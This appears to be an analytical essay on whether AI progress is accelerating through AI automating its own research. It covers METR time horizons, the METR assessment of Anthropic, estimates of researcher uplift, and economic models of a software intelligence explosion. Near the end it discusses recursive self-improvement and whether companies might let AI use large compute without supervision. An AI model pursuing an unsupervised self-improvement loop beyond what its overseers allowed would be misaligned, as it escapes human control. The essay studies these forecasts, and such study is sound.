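Bigger training runs could also explain a jump by a particular model. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, and Todd inferred from this that the model was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic had made some of its future progress early and would struggle to repeat the increase. Computing power is a weaker explanation for the break in 2024, because the trend line would steepen only if computing power grew faster than before. According to *METR Time Horizons*, companies got the extra progress of 2024 and 2025 without increasing their compute costs any faster.

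Horizons could accelerate because of how METR defines them. Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, which gives it a 50% chance of lasting 17 hours. If that risk falls in equal steps to 3%, 2% and 1%, the horizon grows to 23, 34 and then 69 hours, and at zero risk it would be infinite. This happens even though the AI's reliability has improved at a constant rate and research hasn't sped up. Todd mentions a similar argument, that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on Todd's essay doubted this, because a junior programmer who can handle tasks of several weeks still can't lead a project that takes years.

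Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but no scale of AI ability has units like that. This is a good reason not to attach much meaning to the exact size of a speed-up. It is a weaker objection to a break that appears at about the same time on several scales, although that agreement would be stronger evidence if the scales measured more varied skills.

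Companies may also have improved their models mainly at the kinds of work that benchmarks contain. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. METR's latest update included tasks that need more judgement, and the models did badly on them. For example, the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

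A model can score low on such work and still be improving quickly, so a slower trend would be stronger evidence against acceleration than low scores are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and some of the gap may come from converting one measure into another, but the comparison suggests that the speed-up on benchmarks overstates the speed-up in ordinary research work.

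A combined trend can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd found that the total revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's grew tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. The performance of the best AI model could accelerate in the same way if a company that had always improved faster than its rivals took the lead.

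### S-curves fitted to the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, four days before Altman announced the takeoff.

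The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers aren't directly comparable. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of 10% counted equally for a two-minute horizon and a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizon itself, so almost all of the error depends on the few most recent models.

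They also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, an AI's overall ability is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each of these follows its own S-curve:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot h_{\text{base}} \cdot (1 + \gamma_2 \cdot h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

Here h is the time horizon, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. As basic ability levels off, gains in reasoning keep total ability climbing. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves can look roughly exponential until the last curve passes its inflection point. Their fit put the inflection points at November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to replace them with their own.

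METR responds to S-curve models in general by saying that nobody has seen the growth in time horizons slow down. When the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

Later models fit the simple S-curve poorly. The curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours, because an inflection point is halfway to the ceiling and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, at 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also thought that this result, though noisy, seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth.

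The two-part model has held up better, because it allowed fast growth until June 2026. METR's November update shows no slowdown since, but it may be too soon to see one. The idea behind the model could be right even if its dates are wrong. If AI progress has been a series of S-curves, it will continue only as long as researchers keep finding new techniques.

### Why a steeper line is not yet a takeoff

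AI progress sped up on the measures with the best records. Time horizons are growing a little under twice as fast as they did when they doubled every seven months. But that pace is about the same as it has been since 2024, so METR's public series shows no clear sign of a further speed-up.

A good invention could also cause a single change of slope as part of continued progress. Reasoning models made AI improve faster in areas where computers can check the answers, and people could have invented them without any help from AI. If AI were now speeding up its own development, doubling times should keep shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every later one does too, horizons will be about 10 times as long in a year and about 100 times as long in two. If each later doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, they will be about 14 times as long in a year and nearly 1,400 times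 as long in two. With tests as imprecise as those for Opus 4.6, one year of results wouldn't be enough to distinguish these two cases, but two years probably would.

A second change of slope so soon after the first would be more suggestive, and there may have been one at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Even a threefold speedup would not show whether the extra speed came from AI or from people with more chips and better ideas.

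## Whether AI is causing the speed-up

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. A company may buy chips faster, hire more researchers, collect better training data or find a new method, as OpenAI did with reasoning models in 2024. To credit AI with a speed-up, you have to estimate how fast researchers would have made progress without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

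Data, methods and computing power are also hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help mainly in large training runs. If so, a company that trains a bigger model can appear to have developed better methods even if it only used more computing power. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

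### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

Amdahl's law says that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose researchers spend half of their time writing code, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. In a ten-hour job, the five hours of coding now take about 38 minutes, while the other five hours stay the same. The whole job takes about 5.6 hours, so the researchers work only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, they would only work twice as fast. To work ten times as fast, they would need AI's help with at least 90% of their work.

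The formula holds only if each project still needs the same amount of coding and the same amount of everything else. Researchers can often change that mix. If coding is fast, they might try ten experiments instead of spending a week thinking about which one to run, and faster coding then speeds up the project more than the formula predicts.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the cause comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and conducted about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz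 quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented", but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic's previous estimate, which excluded the newest of them, was about 1.7.

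Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no speed-up to explain. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offered two possible reasons why this was lower than 1.9. Anthropic's older scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace.

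METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so the 80% applies to autumn 2026, not the whole year. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". If METR is right, AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by helping people.

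METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for how much compute went into each kind of training, so it could check directly whether that growth had sped up.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that they also cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted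 version.

The 80% is therefore an expert judgement that the public has to take on trust, which METR regrets. The hidden evidence may not be decisive either, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Still, it was evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed one of its warning thresholds in July.

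### Rival explanations

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's finding in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, by suggesting that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier, rather than from AI doing research. When the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, nearly all of the change came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast.

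This would explain why the best score from any company has risen at about the same rate since 2024. If AI had doubled the pace of research on top of the gain from reasoning models, that rate should have increased a second time, and it hasn't. METR's remark about other factors in late 2025 is compatible with this explanation, but its 80% figure is not, at least for autumn 2026. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and would probably have noticed a sudden expansion. If reasoning training arrived late at Anthropic, the company's trend should steepen once and then stay straight. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the trend should steepen again, both at Anthropic and at its competitors.

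Part of the rise may also be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart, in which the recent trend climbs about 29 AECI points a year. The same data fit quite well if Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos, a model that was probably much larger than its predecessors, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. If the jump came from the model's size, AI's help with research contributed little to it. Mythos also can't have helped much with its own development, since researchers can't use a model before it exists, and dprkay expects a further delay before its help shows up in newer models.

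A third explanation concerns the chips that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company also needs compute to find out which ideas work before it trains a big model. Once AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas, argues Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

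$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive and the company quadruples their compute. The extra labour alone would speed up software progress about 2.1 times, the extra compute alone about 1.9 times, and both together four times. On this accounting, AI is responsible for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is divided in the same proportion, AI's share is 44%. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

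The calculation assumes that Anthropic's research compute grew as fast as AI raised its researchers' productivity. Compute may have grown more slowly, because chips are expensive and the company also needs them to train models and serve customers. In that case, AI accounts for more of the speed-up. Anthropic could also have sped up without AI's help by moving chips from safety research to capabilities research. It had planned to let METR check how it divided its compute between the two, but ended the check before METR reached a conclusion.

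METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, in a sense. If Anthropic added research chips only because AI had given its staff more ideas to test, then without AI the company would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips, and AI caused nearly all of that gain. But AI could not have produced the gain without the chips. For the claim that AI is behind the speed-up, it is enough that the speed-up would not have happened without AI. The need for chips matters more for whether the process can sustain itself.

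### What Anthropic's code figures imply

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It also reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so the increase came only after AI began writing and running code by itself.

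If AI writes a large share of a company's code, that is only weak evidence that the company has become more productive. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. In one of Anthropic's own examples, from April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save the company four years. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

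Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research the eightfold rise in code represents. He stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with him. He assumed that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and that AI helps with nothing except code. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

$$Y = (\text{code})^{0.5} \times (\text{other work})^{0.5}$$

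If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and the estimated uplift barely changed. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers would spend only about 17% of their time on code, leaving much more time for everything else. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast, and their uplift would be 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend 95% of their time on it, so they would need to write it only about four times as fast, and their uplift would be 3.07. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code, the uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66.

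These results conflict with the bottleneck formula, which gave at most a twofold speed-up when half the work is coding. If every extra piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, the amount of code could also no more than double, but at Anthropic it rose eightfold. Either easily produced code has replaced some of the other work, as Kwa supposes, or much of the extra code adds little to the research. In the latter case, the other work could limit research as much as before, and the uplift could still be below two.

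Kwa takes this possibility seriously. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code to a task when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by a factor of 1.83, in the middle of that range, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is only about two. People may also write code that is barely useful, or write more of it because doing so with AI is fun. For example, Kwa reports that METR staff have redone all of a project's statistics just to check one result. A reader of Kwa's post said that AI made it easier to test more product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

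Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably over 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems fair for mid-2026 if the extra code was mostly useful, which only Anthropic can check. His estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out any help with work other than coding. Anthropic has some evidence that Claude provides such help. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, showed various models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people chose badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but it does suggest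 that the models' judgement was improving.

Anthropic also gave a team of AI agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

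### Why self-reports mislead

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Cotra reports that by autumn, staff were informally estimating about twelve times as much.

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. METR took tasks that experienced open-source developers needed to do and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. People rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have little to check their impression against.

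The trial used the AI of early 2025 and developers who mostly had little practice with it, so it can't show how useful AI is at Anthropic now. Still, it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor in March, their true uplift was about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. But nobody knows whether the error is similar for different people using much better tools.

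METR's newer results are more favourable to AI. The AI Futures Project reports that a later study found AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought the true figure was higher, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part, presumably to avoid doing some of their work without it. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift at a factor of around two. According to Kwa, METR could not check this with another randomised trial because by then too many developers insisted on using AI. Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure uplift, but they become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will work without it.

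The wording of a company's survey questions can also affect the results. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind its fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it. A researcher who answers "four times" could reasonably mean the amount of code written, the number of experiments run or the speed of the whole project, and these could differ widely.

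### From uplift to the pace of progress

Even a perfect measure of uplift would not be enough to calculate the pace multiplier, because progress also depends on chips. If AI doubles what researchers get done, models improve less than twice as fast. Cotra works backwards from a doubled pace to the uplift it would require.

A model's ability depends on the compute used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods, and AI researchers mainly improve the methods. If compute and methods each used to supply half of all progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

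Better methods come from both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of researchers' productivity. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so this productivity gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, AI may need to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though the figure could be much higher or lower.

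In the bottleneck formula, a tenfold uplift requires AI to speed up at least 90% of everything researchers do, including reading, discussion and deciding what to try. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside. She finds the tenfold figure surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report. But if the staff overestimate their own speed, as METR's developers did, the agreement may be a coincidence.

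Kwa's estimate implies a much smaller speed-up. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.83 makes methods improve 1.77 times as fast. If methods supply between half and two-thirds of progress, AI progress overall runs about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's April 2026 description of the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling caused by AI. AI could have nearly doubled the pace by October only if the uplift had risen several-fold in about half a year.

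This could have happened. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and the models improved again over the summer. But METR's estimate covers the whole year from October 2025, and Kwa's figures suggest that AI helped much less in the first half of that year. Either AI helped with far more than code, or something else caused much of the year's speed-up.

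Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches a simple calculation: if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have brought the pace to 1.72. They point out that speeding up progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, for the reasons Cotra gives.

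The figure combines a share that METR guessed for autumn 2026 with a pace averaged over a year. If the pace rose during that year, AI's contribution by the end of it could be larger than 1.7. The result is also sensitive to both inputs. The table applies the same arithmetic to METR's 80% and to the 44% that follows from sharing the credit with research compute:

| Overall pace, compared with before October 2025 | AI's part if its share is 44% | AI's part if its share is 80% |
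|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.84 | 2.52 |

A pace of 1.04 would be indistinguishable from a slightly better year than usual, while 2.52 would mean that AI had more than doubled the speed of progress by itself. Kwa's code figures suggest a pace of about 1.4 to 1.5, in the middle of the table, and they don't depend on METR's redacted evidence. AI was therefore probably speeding up Anthropic's research substantially in 2026, but it is much less certain that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how fast its research compute had grown each year since 2024, which wouldn't reveal how it trains its models.

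## Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, that could be a one-time gain, after which the pace stays where it is. In a feedback loop, each gain brings the next one sooner. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. After a one-time doubling, they would improve by 20 points every year. In a feedback loop, they might improve by 20 points in the first year, 35 in the second and 70 in the third. The first year is the same in both cases, so a doubled pace can't show which one has happened.

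A one-time gain could still matter a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that, and he thinks the world couldn't handle that pace. But only a feedback loop leads to the intelligence explosion that Good described. Forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion if progress would keep accelerating without more chips or human staff.

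### A model of the loop

Economists often describe innovation with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varphi} R^{\lambda}$$

Here A is how much useful work the software gets out of a given number of chips. R is the amount of research effort, c is a constant, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves.

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. It is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.7, twice the effort brings 1.6 times the progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 0, a fixed research effort adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

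Now suppose AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varphi+\lambda}$$

If φ + λ equals 1, A grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. In general, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1 − φ − λ) times as long as the last. If φ = 0, that factor is about 0.87 when λ = 1.2, so the doublings keep getting shorter, and about 1.23 when λ = 0.7, so they keep getting longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

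| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

A λ above 1 is unrealistic by itself, but φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8 would give the same times as the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, AI still improves AI, and the software is a thousand times as efficient after 30 years, but the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating.

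For φ below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1, where

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}$$

This ratio, r, is often called the returns to software research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.7, the software becomes only 1.6 times as efficient, and the next doubling of effort takes longer.

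### Estimates of r

If research effort has been doubling every 24 months and software efficiency every 18, r is 24/18, or about 1.3. Both doubling times are hard to estimate for AI, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* looked at software research more generally, which is arguably the closest stand-in.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several older ones. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI studied chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision and language models. Davidson produced two estimates with colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. One, with Houlden, used data on computer vision. The other, with Eth, compared the rate of software improvement in various domains with the growth in research inputs.

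| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Various domains | None given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

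Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The chess estimate has a narrow range because it reflects only the statistical error in one data set, not the uncertainty about whether research on chess programs resembles research on language models. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and finds the evidence for r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain.

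Tadepalli also objects to using a single number. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

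Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster but then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same chips across all of them. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and whether the loop accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

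Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how quickly AI needs less computing power for the same task, and found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives the r of 1.07. The most relevant estimate tracked the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Used alone, it would put r at about 1.4, but it comes from a small number of models over a short period.

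The estimate for capability relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Software accounts for somewhat under half of the growth in horizons, and more computing power accounts for the rest. The resulting r is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate is probably too high, because it treats a task's length as the only thing that makes it hard for AI. Research also involves judging which results matter, and AI's horizons on ordinary work inside OpenAI have grown more slowly than benchmark scores implied.

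Both conditions held in 49% of the 200,000 simulations Tadepalli ran with different values for the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Companies that know how much cheaper their models have become to run could greatly reduce this uncertainty by publishing the figures.

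### Whether experiments hold the loop back

AI systems that do research need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. Tadepalli's paper leaves out the chips for experiments, so its results can't show whether a shortage of them would stop the feedback loop.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. The two are good substitutes if researchers can think harder and run fewer tests, but poor ones if every idea needs a large test run. The table below shows how much faster research runs as AI supplies more labour, in an invented case where labour and experiments are equally important at the start and the chips for experiments stay the same. The numbers in brackets are elasticities of substitution, the usual measure of how easily one input can replace another.

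| Research labour | Poor substitutes (0.5) | Intermediate (1) | Good substitutes (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 270 |

A company that had only doubled its research labour could hardly tell which column of the table it was in. But with poor substitutes, research can never run more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers the company has.

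*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this elasticity with two models. Compute and labour came out as good substitutes in the basic model but poor ones in the second, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether an idea that works in a small AI model also works in a big one. Davidson also suggests that many new methods may appear only when companies train at a larger scale than before. If so, AI couldn't discover them early by reasoning more.

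Even in the intermediate case, r has to be well above 1. Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If AI keeps adding labour but the chips for experiments stay fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows, so a self-sustaining loop needs r to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The estimates of r also fall if part of past progress came from extra chips. Suppose research compute had grown threefold a year while staff grew 2.4-fold. Total research effort would then have grown about 2.6-fold a year, and Tadepalli's efficiency figures would give an r of about 0.95, roughly half what a loop on fixed chips needs.

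In practice, the number of chips isn't fixed. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. As long as this growth continues, AI researchers will have more chips for experiments, and progress could stay fast even if software alone can't sustain it. But two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to about $640 billion. A speed-up that depends on such growth will fade when the company can no longer pay for more chips.

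### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is improving AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep producing better models in a closed loop, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency as it goes on. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and thinks that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

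One source of friction is that AI does best when it has a single number to improve. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best human researchers combine many ideas without making the model worse at what it could already do. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. Anthropic's experiment with a team of AI agents fits his account, since the agents' high score didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

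Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from having three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Putting an AI in charge might not help much, because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas. In Jones's equation, a thousand copies count as a thousand times the effort, but λ is low because much of that effort is wasted on repetition.

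People also decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks companies will happily let AI run optimisations that cost less than $1 million a day, but are unlikely to give it billions of dollars' worth of chips to use without supervision. He considers this a small source of friction. Companies could also choose to remove it, especially if a rival did so first.

Lambert's argument draws on what Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. In the model, this corresponds to a low φ. As evidence, Lambert cites a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. This is a weak guide to AI research, since AI can increase the number of researchers much faster than a population grows. A better reason to expect a brake is that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements.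 Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

Lambert wrote the essay earlier in 2026 and predicted that the year would feel like a huge step, so a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't contradict him. He compared such steps to the bottom of an S-curve, which always feels exponential. His forecast would be wrong if the pace kept rising after companies had learned to use AI agents well.

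### The case that the gains will compound

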